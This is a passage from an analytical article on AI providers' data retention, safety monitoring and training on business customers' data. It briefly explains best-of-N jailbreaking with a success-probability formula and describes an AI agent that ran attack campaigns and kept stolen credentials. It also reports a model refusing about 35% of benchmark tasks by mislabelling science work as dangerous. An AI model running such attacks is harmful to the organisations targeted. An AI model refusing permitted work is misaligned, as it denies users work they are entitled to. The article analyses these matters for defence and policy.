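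Mistral also sells applications, including Vibe, which helps staff with office work and coding. A software company that builds an office assistant on Mistral's models therefore competes with its own supplier. Mohiuddin admitted that Anthropic has the same conflict.

Mistral may learn more about its customers through its engineers than through its servers. AI labs send staff known as forward-deployed engineers to install AI at customers. Semafor wrote that these engineers return with a deep understanding of how banks and manufacturers operate, and that to a suspicious eye this "looks a lot like reconnaissance". Mistral does similar work. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* reported in 2025 that most of Mistral's business came from helping companies deploy AI. Mensch said that Mistral works with manufacturers, biotech companies and financial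 firms "to identify the most important use cases" and then does the integration.

An engineer who spends three months at the bank choosing which credit decisions to automate will understand its lending rules well, even if every prompt stays on the bank's own servers. Open weights don't prevent this. The bank has to rely on a confidentiality agreement, as it would with a consultant, and on Mistral not wanting to become a lender.

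Mensch also said in 2025 that more of the work of coordinating AI agents would move to Mistral's servers, "managed by us". This fits poorly with his advice a year later that businesses should keep control of their AI. But he added that Mistral was bringing these functions to a platform that customers can run themselves. He said they could go on maintaining the software "even if we disappear", which a closed provider's customers could not do with a model kept on the provider's own servers.

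### Ecosia

Mensch's advice doesn't always lead to Mistral, but Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, chose the company for reasons similar to his. In May 2026, Ecosia announced that it had replaced OpenAI with Mistral and was running its AI almost entirely on the European provider's model. In *Our AI just got even better*, it cited independence from foreign politics and a possible route to hosting its own AI.

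By October Ecosia had decided to leave. Its founder, Christian Kroll, told Politico he was disappointed with the quality of Mistral's models and thought them a year behind the competition. According to Punto Informatico's *Ecosia abbandona Mistral, delusa dalla qualità dei modelli AI*, he also complained of overloaded servers and said Ecosia was too big a customer for Mistral. He objected as well to the nuclear power in France's electricity supply and to Mistral's foreign investors. The Decoder had put American investors' share of the company at about 30%.

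Ecosia chose Melious, a German service that offers more than 60 open models and sends requests to European hosts, rather than go back to OpenAI. The models Kroll named, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, are all Chinese. He said the change had roughly halved Ecosia's costs and improved quality. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder, replied by offering early access to Large 4, but Kroll didn't seem inclined to reconsider. In a later interview, described in Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*, he said the move was towards open models in general and had little to do with their country of origin.

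Kroll's figures are one customer's account of its own bills, and a search engine's needs differ from a bank's. Still, his decision is some evidence that Mensch's argument is more than a sales pitch. A company that takes it seriously can buy from any of Mistral's competitors that offer open models, and Mistral can lose the sale on quality and price. However, Ecosia doesn't yet run a model on its own machines, so its users' questions go to someone else's servers, as they did when it used OpenAI.

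## Do closed providers keep business customers' data?

Closed providers keep business customers' data, usually for about 30 days, and did so long before Mensch wrote his post. He claimed that they increasingly keep it and, in The Next Web's paraphrase, now force customers to accept this. The best test of that claim is what happened to businesses that had arranged for a provider to keep none of their data.

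In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that arrangement for its most capable models, then began restoring it in September on new terms. OpenAI offered it throughout. So Mensch was right about one important provider when he wrote, but would be less right today.

### Thirty days or nothing

Providers keep prompts and answers mainly to catch abuse, such as fraud or attempts to write malware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all delete the text of ordinary API requests and answers after about 30 days. But Anthropic's chat products for businesses keep a conversation until a user deletes it.

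Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention instead. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives the terms as they stood on 7 June 2026, two days before the change. Anthropic stored nothing after returning the answer, except where the law required it or where it needed the text to combat misuse. If its systems flagged a session, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement.

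The arrangement covered ordinary requests and Claude Code, but Anthropic kept batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deleted them. OpenAI's version has similar gaps. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* lists stored conversations, files, batches and videos among the features that have their own rules. Mistral's zero-retention terms exclude much the same things.

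A business can also use a closed model through a cloud company. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts models from many makers. Part of its appeal was that the customer's text stayed with Amazon. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), the text stayed with Amazon for every Claude model on Bedrock before Fable 5.

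The data a cloud company keeps depends partly on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in its version of 4 November 2026, covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When a customer uses one of OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days if a classifier (software that sorts text into categories such as harmless or suspicious) flags it. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this rule. Because AWS hosts both kinds of model, the difference slightly supports Mensch's warning.

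### The New York Times order

The best-known case of a provider keeping data longer than it had promised resulted from a court order. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for training models on its articles. As Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and within days she refused because she thought it too early to weigh the burden against the value of the evidence.

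On 9 October 2025 the court approved a deal between the two sides that ended the order's general preservation duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from selected accounts.

The order did not cover enterprise customers, and OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention agreements because the company had never held their data. OpenAI did hold logs for businesses that used the ordinary API without such an agreement, so that explanation does not apply to them.

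Some coverage of Mensch's post, including The Next Web's, connected his claim with this order, but the order is weak evidence for it. A judge imposed the order, OpenAI opposed it, and the general duty had ended nine months before Mensch wrote. The case is better evidence that a court can stop a provider from keeping a promise to delete text, though such an order doesn't affect text the provider never stored.

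### Anthropic's rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic classed both as Covered Models, its term for models whose abilities make misuse more dangerous, and announced that it would require every prompt and answer to be kept for 30 days.

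The rule applied wherever a customer used the models, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) told the research firm's clients that, for requests to these models, the rule overrode any zero-retention agreement they had negotiated, and that they could not opt out.

A customer with such an agreement had to switch retention on before it could use Fable 5. It could do this in one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep zero retention in the others. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also says that older models stayed on their existing terms and that nothing changed for businesses whose data Anthropic already kept. "Forcing" is therefore fair for a business that needed Fable 5, but an exaggeration for one that could manage with an older model.

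Anthropic attached several conditions to the stored text:

- It would delete the text automatically after 30 days, unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required longer storage. For flagged text, the general limit of two years applied.
- By default, none of its staff could read the text. A small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled process, for example after a flag.
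- A tamper-proof log would record every time a reviewer opened the text, and reviewers could not edit or suppress the entries.
- Eligible customers could add encryption keys that they managed themselves.
- It would not train models on the text or use it for any purpose other than safety.

These controls are stricter than those most software suppliers offer, but they are promises about text that Anthropic holds. Before June, some of these customers could count on Anthropic not having that text at all.

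Anthropic's rule fits Mensch's wording much better than the New York Times order does. The rule was less than four weeks old when his post appeared, it increased the amount of data a provider stored, and customers had to accept it if they wanted the model. Mensch may have had the rule in mind, but this is an inference because he named no company. If he did, his use of the plural was too broad, because OpenAI had made no such change.

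### Why Anthropic wanted the text

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a chance q of working, the chance that at least one of n versions works is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 0.5%, so the safeguards stop 199 out of 200 attempts. An attacker who tries 300 versions still has a 78% chance of success. A filter that keeps no record of past requests can't detect the campaign, but software that can compare requests could detect it after the first few dozen.

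Other attacks consist of requests that each look innocent on their own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A thief who has stolen a bank's API key is also hard to catch, because each request seems to come from the bank.

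Anthropic has also reported real cases, including an operation against roughly 50 organisations that it described in September 2026. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites the operation as the kind of attack that checks on individual requests miss.

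These are good reasons to keep text for a while, but they don't establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted that Anthropic had argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing that this had to be 30 days. Forrester pointed out that the figure matches a White House executive order under which labs can voluntarily share new models with the government before release. Forrester also called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". The matching number is weak evidence of a connection, and a simpler explanation is that Anthropic already kept most business customers' API data for 30 days.

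Anthropic also expected to lose business because of the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it called the rule essential but wrote that it would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. A company that mainly wanted its customers' secrets might have chosen a quieter way to get them, so this admission somewhat supports the safety motive. It doesn't show what Anthropic might do with the text once it has it. That depends on its promise about training and how well a customer can check that promise.

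### Microsoft, ARC Prize and the banks

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within days of the launch, while its lawyers examined the new terms. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which follows a story in The Verge, reports that Microsoft was selling the model to customers through GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry at the time. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, the company worried that staff would give the model confidential information and directed them to Microsoft's own alternatives.

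It looks awkward for Microsoft to sell a product that its own staff aren't allowed to use, but each customer can decide about its own data. The episode is also context for Nadella's first essay, which he published the same week, on 14 June.

The problem was more clear-cut for the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning. A private question loses its value if an AI developer has had a chance to study it, so the foundation requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but offered to publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions. Anthropic's promise not to train on the questions was not enough, because the foundation requires providers not to keep them.

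Banks, hospitals and law firms were in a similar position. Help Net Security reports that many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. To let Anthropic hold their data, they would have had to tell their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. They objected to Anthropic's staff reviewing the traffic, not to the monitoring itself, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety.

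Some of the customers with the most sensitive data avoided the new models because of the rule, so Anthropic received less of their data. That is somewhat reassuring about their secrets, but it also left them without the strongest model on the market.

### Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention with its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests.

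Customers with zero retention keep their prompts and answers on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store this data on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the activity but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal a suspension.

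OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention because the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It keeps images that its systems flag as such and has people review them. Subscribers to ChatGPT's consumer plans have never had zero retention.

The term "zero retention" is accurate only for OpenAI, because the customer still keeps the text. That matters to the bank because OpenAI's staff can't browse records that the bank holds, and a thief who breaks into OpenAI won't find a month of them there.

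OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical paper at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed that until then, the public had no technical detail to examine.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. The company had by then spent months on the design with eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a security group for large American financial institutions. Competition with OpenAI may well have hurried the work along. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

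The system opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends a prompt and Anthropic's model answers it.
2. The system writes an encrypted record to storage in the customer's own cloud account. The record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. Anthropic or the cloud company then deletes its temporary copy.
3. Monitoring software scans the stored records from time to time for signs of an attack, a stolen key or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions.
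4. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that gives the type of harm and the reference numbers of the suspicious exchanges, without their text.
5. The customer's security team investigates. On Anthropic's own platform it has seven days to respond, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic receives an alert too but cannot open the records.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that eligible customers still have to keep the text for 30 days, but on their own cloud service and under their own encryption keys. In August Anthropic had described its retention policy as essential, but three months later it was willing to let these customers hold the text instead of holding it itself.

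Customers also have limited control over the records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing the documentation, that a customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly because the system saves them in a protected format. Although the monitoring software can open the bank's records, the bank would be wise to keep separate logs if it wants to investigate an alert quickly.

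The system still isn't available on Microsoft Foundry, and it doesn't cover uploaded files, batch jobs or the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Businesses that aren't eligible or haven't set it up remain under the June rule. Individual subscribers do too, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted in September. On 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on every platform.

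In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero retention for their own internal applications. It describes this exemption as temporary and reserves the right to withdraw it. AWS gives an end date of 31 December 2026 for customers on Bedrock.

The retention rule has never covered every Claude model either. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic exempted its newest Opus model.

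### Staff and software

Both companies promise these customers that provider staff cannot read the stored text, but that promise does not cover the provider's software. Encryption scrambles a record in storage, so a person who opens the file without the key sees gibberish. To detect an attack, software has to get the key, decrypt the text in a computer's memory and read it, no matter who owns the disk. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, made this point in August and criticized both companies for not explaining how their software would do it.

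How much this matters depends on what leaves the scanner. If an alert can name only one of 16 types of harm and one of four levels of severity, it has 64 possible values, or six bits of information. The 3,000-word file in the loan officer's request holds more than 100,000 bits as plain text. A scanner that reports only six bits per alert is a very poor tool for spying on customers, because nobody could work out a bank's lending criteria from even a few hundred alerts.

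Customers have to trust that the scanner reports only this much. Anthropic designs it and decides what counts as suspicious, even where a cloud company runs it. An update could extend the search beyond cyberattacks, and customers might not notice. When The Batch compared the two systems, neither company had published an independent audit or its exact criteria for unsafe behaviour. An audit would be more useful to customers than further assurances from either company.

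Like the scanner, the model has to process every prompt, even under zero retention. OpenAI is trying to develop a technique it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model is processing them. Metz reported in November that this was in alpha, a very early stage of testing. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can already keep its prompts and answers hidden from the model's developer.

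In a lawsuit like the New York Times case, a court might try to obtain logs that a provider's customers hold for the provider's safety system. According to The Batch's article, neither company had addressed this possibility.

### A law firm's prompt in May, July and October

Suppose a law firm has a zero-retention agreement. One of its lawyers pastes a client's draft merger contract into a prompt and asks which clauses favour the other side. The firm can send the prompt directly to Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock. It uses an older Claude model in May 2026, Fable 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in October.

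| Date and route | Where the text is stored | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, direct | Nowhere, unless flagged | Up to two years if flagged | Nobody, unless flagged |
| May, Bedrock | Nowhere | Not stored | Nobody |
| July, direct | Anthropic | 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| July, Bedrock | Outside AWS, according to AWS; inside AWS, according to Anthropic | 30 days, or longer if flagged | Human reviewers, probably Anthropic's |
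| October, direct | Anthropic | 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| October, Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS reviewers |

The October rows apply only if the firm did not have the temporary exemption. If it had the exemption, neither company would normally have stored the text.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic kept the data of businesses that used Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in July, because Anthropic and AWS described the arrangement differently. AWS's launch post of 9 June warned customers that once they opted in by choosing a setting called provider_data_share, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* tested the model in early July and found that it still allowed no other setting. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* concluded that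 AWS had turned from a neutral broker into "a passthrough".

Yet in July Anthropic told Bedrock customers, in its article on retention, that the stored data "stays in AWS". The two accounts may differ because AWS was describing what the setting permitted and Anthropic was describing what happened in practice. A careful law firm would have relied on AWS's warning, since it was less reassuring and came from the company handling the firm's data.

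AWS seems to have changed the arrangement in August. AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention*, a technical reference, still listed only the old settings on 31 July. By about 1 September, when AWS announced Fable 5.1, customers had to choose a new setting called aws_review, under which AWS stores the text in its own systems and does any human review itself. The 23 October version of AWS's *Data retention* adds that Bedrock does not share content with model makers "today", which leaves open what happened between June and August.

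AWS's pages are not quite consistent on how much its reviewers may read in October. On the data-retention page, AWS reserves the right to review any request to a Fable model, but its abuse-detection page mentions human review only of text that a classifier has flagged. The firm should assume the broader right of review applies until AWS says otherwise in writing.

A merger contract is unlikely to trigger a classifier, but a law firm's lawyers may also paste in malware when defending an alleged hacker, or biology when advising a drug company. Fable 5's safeguards have sometimes mistaken harmless work for dangerous work. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that the model refused about 35% of them and labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". The classifiers that trigger a human review may be different, but if they make similar mistakes, the files most likely to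 reach a reviewer will include some that the firm most wants to protect.

The firm could confuse Bedrock with Claude Platform on AWS, another AWS product, where Anthropic handles the stored data under the same controls as on its own API. If the firm lets Bedrock send requests to whichever region has spare capacity, AWS stores the text in the region that processed it. A firm that has promised a client to keep documents in one country should switch this routing off.

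In all three months, the firm could have avoided having any data stored by staying with an older Claude model on Bedrock, because AWS did not change the terms for models from before Fable 5. If it has been using the newer models under the temporary exemption, it needs to have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards working by the end of December. Otherwise, AWS says storage for up to 30 days will resume on 1 January 2027.

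## Do providers learn from what businesses send them?

Closed providers learn from their business customers in several ways, but the public evidence doesn't support the biggest fear, that a bank's files help train a model its competitors also use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise not to train on business customers' content by default, and nobody has published evidence that any of them broke that promise.

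A provider can also learn by counting which tasks its customers are doing, sending engineers to work inside a customer's business, or recording what people do in its applications. Mensch's claim that the provider sees a company's context and learns from it could refer to any of these.

### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's ban is one of the broadest. The May 2025 version of its services agreement allows OpenAI to use customer content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may not use it to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. The clause read the same on 9 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training*.

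Anthropic's ban is narrower. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content". That clause alone would not stop a product manager from reading prompts for ideas. But the same terms treat customer content as confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, and looking for product ideas would be hard to justify as either.

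Google promises not to "train or fine-tune any AI/ML models" on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction. A customer, msamo, quotes the clause in *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, a post on Google's developer forum. Google Cloud added the restriction on 28 August 2023 and had logged no later change to it by July 2026.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, where OpenAI can't see the prompts. Microsoft also promises not to train foundation models on those prompts, or use them to improve any product, without the customer's permission. A bank that uses a GPT model this way is relying on Microsoft's promise more than OpenAI's. The arrangement doesn't cover every model Microsoft sells. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), Claude runs on infrastructure that Anthropic manages.

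| Provider | Forbidden by default | Feedback from customers | How a customer can allow training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing or improving its services with customer content | OpenAI may use it without restriction | Opt in through the API dashboard |
| Anthropic | Training models on customer content | Anthropic may use it without obligation | Switch on "Development Partner Mode" |
| Google Cloud | Training or fine-tuning AI models on customer data | Google may use it without restriction, in a US government version of the contract | Give permission or an instruction |
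| Microsoft | Training foundation models on customer data, or improving products with it | Not mentioned in its documentation on data | Give permission or an instruction |

The feedback exception could matter to the bank, as it does with Mistral. The loan officer's comment on a wrong summary is probably feedback, but Anthropic's business terms don't make clear whether the client's accounts, which sit in the same conversation, are feedback too. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in the consumer terms that lets Anthropic train on material a user gives feedback about, even if the user has opted out of training. The bank should get a written answer from Anthropic or switch the feedback buttons off.

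An opt-in protects the bank only to the extent that the bank controls who can accept it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company train models on whatever a customer submits once the customer enables Development Partner Mode. An administrator might switch it on in exchange for some benefit without asking the lending department.

There are smaller gaps as well:

- An employee who pastes a client's accounts into a personal ChatGPT account is using it under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which allow OpenAI to improve its services with users' content.
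- Staff can build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and load them with documents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who shares a GPT gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, copy and modify what is in it. These terms override the main agreement if the two conflict. The licence doesn't mention training, but the bank should ask about it before anyone loads the lending rules into a shared GPT.
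- By default, Google's data-processing terms did not apply to pre-release products under the December 2025 version of its terms (Google Cloud (2025)). The ban on training is a separate clause, so it may still have applied.

The contracts also differ in how much a provider would owe for breaking its promise. Suppose the bank pays €500,000 a year and loses €40 million because a provider deliberately trained on its lending rules. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the past year's fees, even for deliberate breaches, so the bank might recover €500,000 unless the law gave it more. Anthropic's cap for beta services is at most $1,000. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and secret training would probably qualify.

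### InstructGPT and the change of March 2023

OpenAI used to train on some of its API customers' prompts. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, was good at continuing a text but often didn't do what the user wanted. To fix this, OpenAI needed examples of real requests, and it took many of them from the Playground, a web page where API customers could try out models. It had first shown users a notice that it might train on their data. OpenAI didn't use prompts from customers' live products, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered the training prompts for personal information.

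OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the second model scored the answers, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce high-scoring answers more often.

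The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At least for following instructions, training with a few tens of thousands of prompts helped more than making the model a hundred times larger. Customers supplied only the requests, which contractors used to provide the judgement, but the case still shows why a lab might want even small amounts of its customers' data.

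On 1 March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would stop using API data for training unless a customer opted in. Under its terms of 14 March, OpenAI would not use API content to improve its services, but it could use content from its other services, including ChatGPT (OpenAI (2023)). That spring, OpenAI could therefore use company documents that employees pasted into ChatGPT, even if the same documents were protected when the company's software sent them through the API.

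The trend in training on customer data since 2022 has run against Mensch's account of providers taking more and more, but it could reverse. Anthropic used to leave consumer chats out of training by default, but in 2025 it changed its consumer terms so that users have to opt out. Mistral seems to have done something similar to its Team plan in 2026. Anthropic can also change its business terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later and can't apply retroactively, so the bank would have a month to stop sending files.

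### Counting tasks without reading conversations

A provider can find out what its customers are doing without training on their data or letting staff read it. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in December 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short description of the task, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together.
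3. Claude reads some descriptions from each group and gives the group a name, such as "summarising company accounts for credit decisions".
4. The system drops groups that come from too few users, checks the rest for private details, and arranges them under broader headings.

Anthropic's analysts see the names and sizes of the groups. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

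The first Clio study covered a million consumer chats. In September 2025, Anthropic used similar methods on a million records of traffic from its API, where most customers are businesses and developers. It published the results in its *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude. About 44% of the traffic was computing or mathematical work. In 77% of the traffic, customers handed a task over to Claude rather than working through it with Claude. In a January 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found that office and administrative work had grown by about three percentage points in three months, to 13%.

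Samples this large can reveal small changes. Suppose credit summaries make up 0.4% of one sample of a million records and 0.5% of the next. The sampling error of a share *s* in a sample of *n* records is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

which comes to less than 0.01 percentage points for each sample. The increase is about ten times the combined error, so it is almost certainly real. It may still come from one large bank, because a single customer can send thousands of similar requests. An analyst would have to count customers as well as records before concluding that banks in general want credit summaries.

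This is learning from customers in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic itself published the proof. It learned that back-office work is growing, which is useful but doesn't reveal any bank's lending rules. A provider could use the same method to produce much finer categories that only its own staff would see.

The contracts don't clearly allow this. To produce the totals, software has to process each customer's prompts for a purpose other than answering them. Anthropic's commercial terms neither mention such studies nor ban them outright. Anthropic could argue that a total covering hundreds of customers discloses nothing confidential. A strict lawyer would reply that the contract restricts Anthropic's use of confidential information as well as its disclosure. OpenAI would have more trouble justifying a similar study if it used the results to design products, because its clause forbids using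 content to develop or improve its services.

Billing records don't raise this problem because they contain no prompts. When businesses used Claude through Google's cloud in 2024, Anthropic learned how much each customer used the service but not what the customer wrote (Anthropic (2024)). Usage volumes can still be sensitive, however. In January 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that AI providers could infer a customer's size and growth from its use of an API.

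### What embedded engineers leave with

OpenAI created a subsidiary in 2026, the Deployment Company, to put its engineers inside customers' businesses. The company started with $4 billion of investment and took on about 150 engineers by acquiring Tomoro, a consultancy. Its 19 outside backers are private-equity and consulting firms whose portfolios span more than 2,000 companies, which gives it many possible customers.

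An engineer automating credit summaries at the bank has to find out what makes a summary good. The engineer collects old credit files, along with the question staff had to answer about each. Experienced officers then help write a grading standard, perhaps a checklist that gives points for leaving out one-off income and noticing a loan that falls due next year. The engineer also records which loans the officers approved, why, and where they disagreed.

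OpenAI describes doing something similar for John Deere, the tractor maker. OpenAI's engineers reviewed hundreds of real examples with Deere's experts and built a custom system for testing the AI's answers.

The bank needs all this to tell whether its new software works, but a lab could also train with it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model in proportion to

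score − average score

Suppose the model writes four summaries of the same accounts, and they score 9, 5, 5 and 1 points on the checklist. Their differences from the average of 5 are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Training makes the choices behind the first summary more likely and those behind the last one less likely. If all four score zero, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Labs therefore need tasks that are hard but that the model can sometimes do. Epoch AI, a research group that interviewed 18 people from labs and their suppliers, reported in January 2026 that a model should succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time.

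The checklist is the most revealing part because it contains the bank's judgement in a form a machine can apply. A lab could run it on the accounts of invented companies and use the results to train a shared model to lend as this bank does, without including any of the bank's prompts in the training data.

Anthropic's ban on training applies to "Inputs" and "Outputs", meaning what a customer submits to the service and what comes back, so it may not cover a checklist that an engineer typed up after a meeting with loan officers. The confidentiality clauses offer better protection, because they let OpenAI and Anthropic use a customer's confidential information only for purposes covered by the contract. Anthropic must also destroy such information on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. But the clauses don't cover what a provider develops independently, and it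 is hard to prove that an engineer's next checklist came from the bank's rather than from general experience.

Epoch AI's interviews also suggest what the material is worth. Labs typically pay suppliers $200 to $2,000 for a training task, and suppliers discard about 70% of the tasks they make. If an engagement produced 300 tasks and 90 were good enough, those 90 would cost $18,000 to $180,000 on the market. That is a small sum for one engagement, but across 2,000 companies the total would be $36 million to $360 million. These figures overstate the value because an example from a bank's files still needs a grader, and often a working copy of the bank's software, before a lab can train a model on it.

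The contract for the engagement determines who owns the checklist, and the Deployment Company's contracts aren't public. The standard agreements give customers ownership of their inputs and outputs but don't mention grading standards. Under US copyright law, a contractor usually owns what it writes unless it signs the rights away, so the provider would probably own a checklist it wrote if the contract didn't cover ownership. Microsoft, which has its own unit of embedded engineers, advertises that customers keep the results of the work. The bank could ask OpenAI for the same, and for a ban on reusing the examples and checklists for anyone else.

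Google's engineers also do free trial projects using customers' data. In September 2025, Google Cloud moved the rules for this work into its service terms, which also contain its ban on training.

OpenAI has described its deployments as a flywheel that also improves its own products. That supports Mensch's claim that providers learn from the businesses they work with, and it makes somewhat more plausible the suspicion, reported by Semafor, that engineers sent to customers do reconnaissance for the labs. OpenAI's description doesn't show that it has trained a shared model on any customer's grading standard. Customers have also invited these engineers in and can negotiate terms before they arrive, which is hard to do with a standard API contract.

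### Cursor and Grok

Applications can collect better training data than an API can. Cursor, the coding tool that Mohiuddin mentioned, can record a programmer's code, the model's suggestion and what the programmer does next. A programmer who accepts a suggestion and then rewrites half of it has unintentionally produced a correction much like the loan officer's.

In September 2025, Cursor reported that it had improved its autocomplete model by training it on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

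In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its Grok 4.5 model on usage data from Cursor, subject to users' settings. This is a clear case of a lab learning from what people do in an application, and it is closer to Mensch's description than anything in the API contracts. Because users could change those settings, it isn't evidence of a broken promise. It leaves open how many of those users were businesses and how many knew what their settings allowed.

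The case also shows a limit of model providers' promises. If Antithesis's programmers used Claude through Cursor, Anthropic's ban on training would bind Anthropic but wouldn't stop Cursor from using the same code under Cursor's own terms. A business has to check the settings of every application between its staff and the model.

In a second case, from July 2026, xAI's coding tool Grok Build turned out to upload users' code repositories (the folders that hold a program's files and their history) even when users had switched off the setting for improving models.

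It is easy to read that as proof that xAI trained on code it had promised to leave alone. Three things can happen to a repository, though, and the finding establishes only the first:

- **Sending:** the tool copies the code from the programmer's computer to the company's servers. Any coding tool that runs on a remote model has to send some code, but it may need only a few files.
- **Storing:** the company keeps the code after it has finished the task. Deleting it within seconds and keeping it for a year look the same from the programmer's desk.
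- **Training:** the company uses the stored code to change a model's weights.

A model improvement setting controls training. Unless its description promises more, xAI could upload a whole repository without violating the setting. Most people who turn it off probably expect their code not to be uploaded, so the finding is a good reason to distrust a setting's label. Repositories often contain passwords by mistake, and uploading them exposes those passwords whether or not anyone trains on them.

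### What an outsider can check

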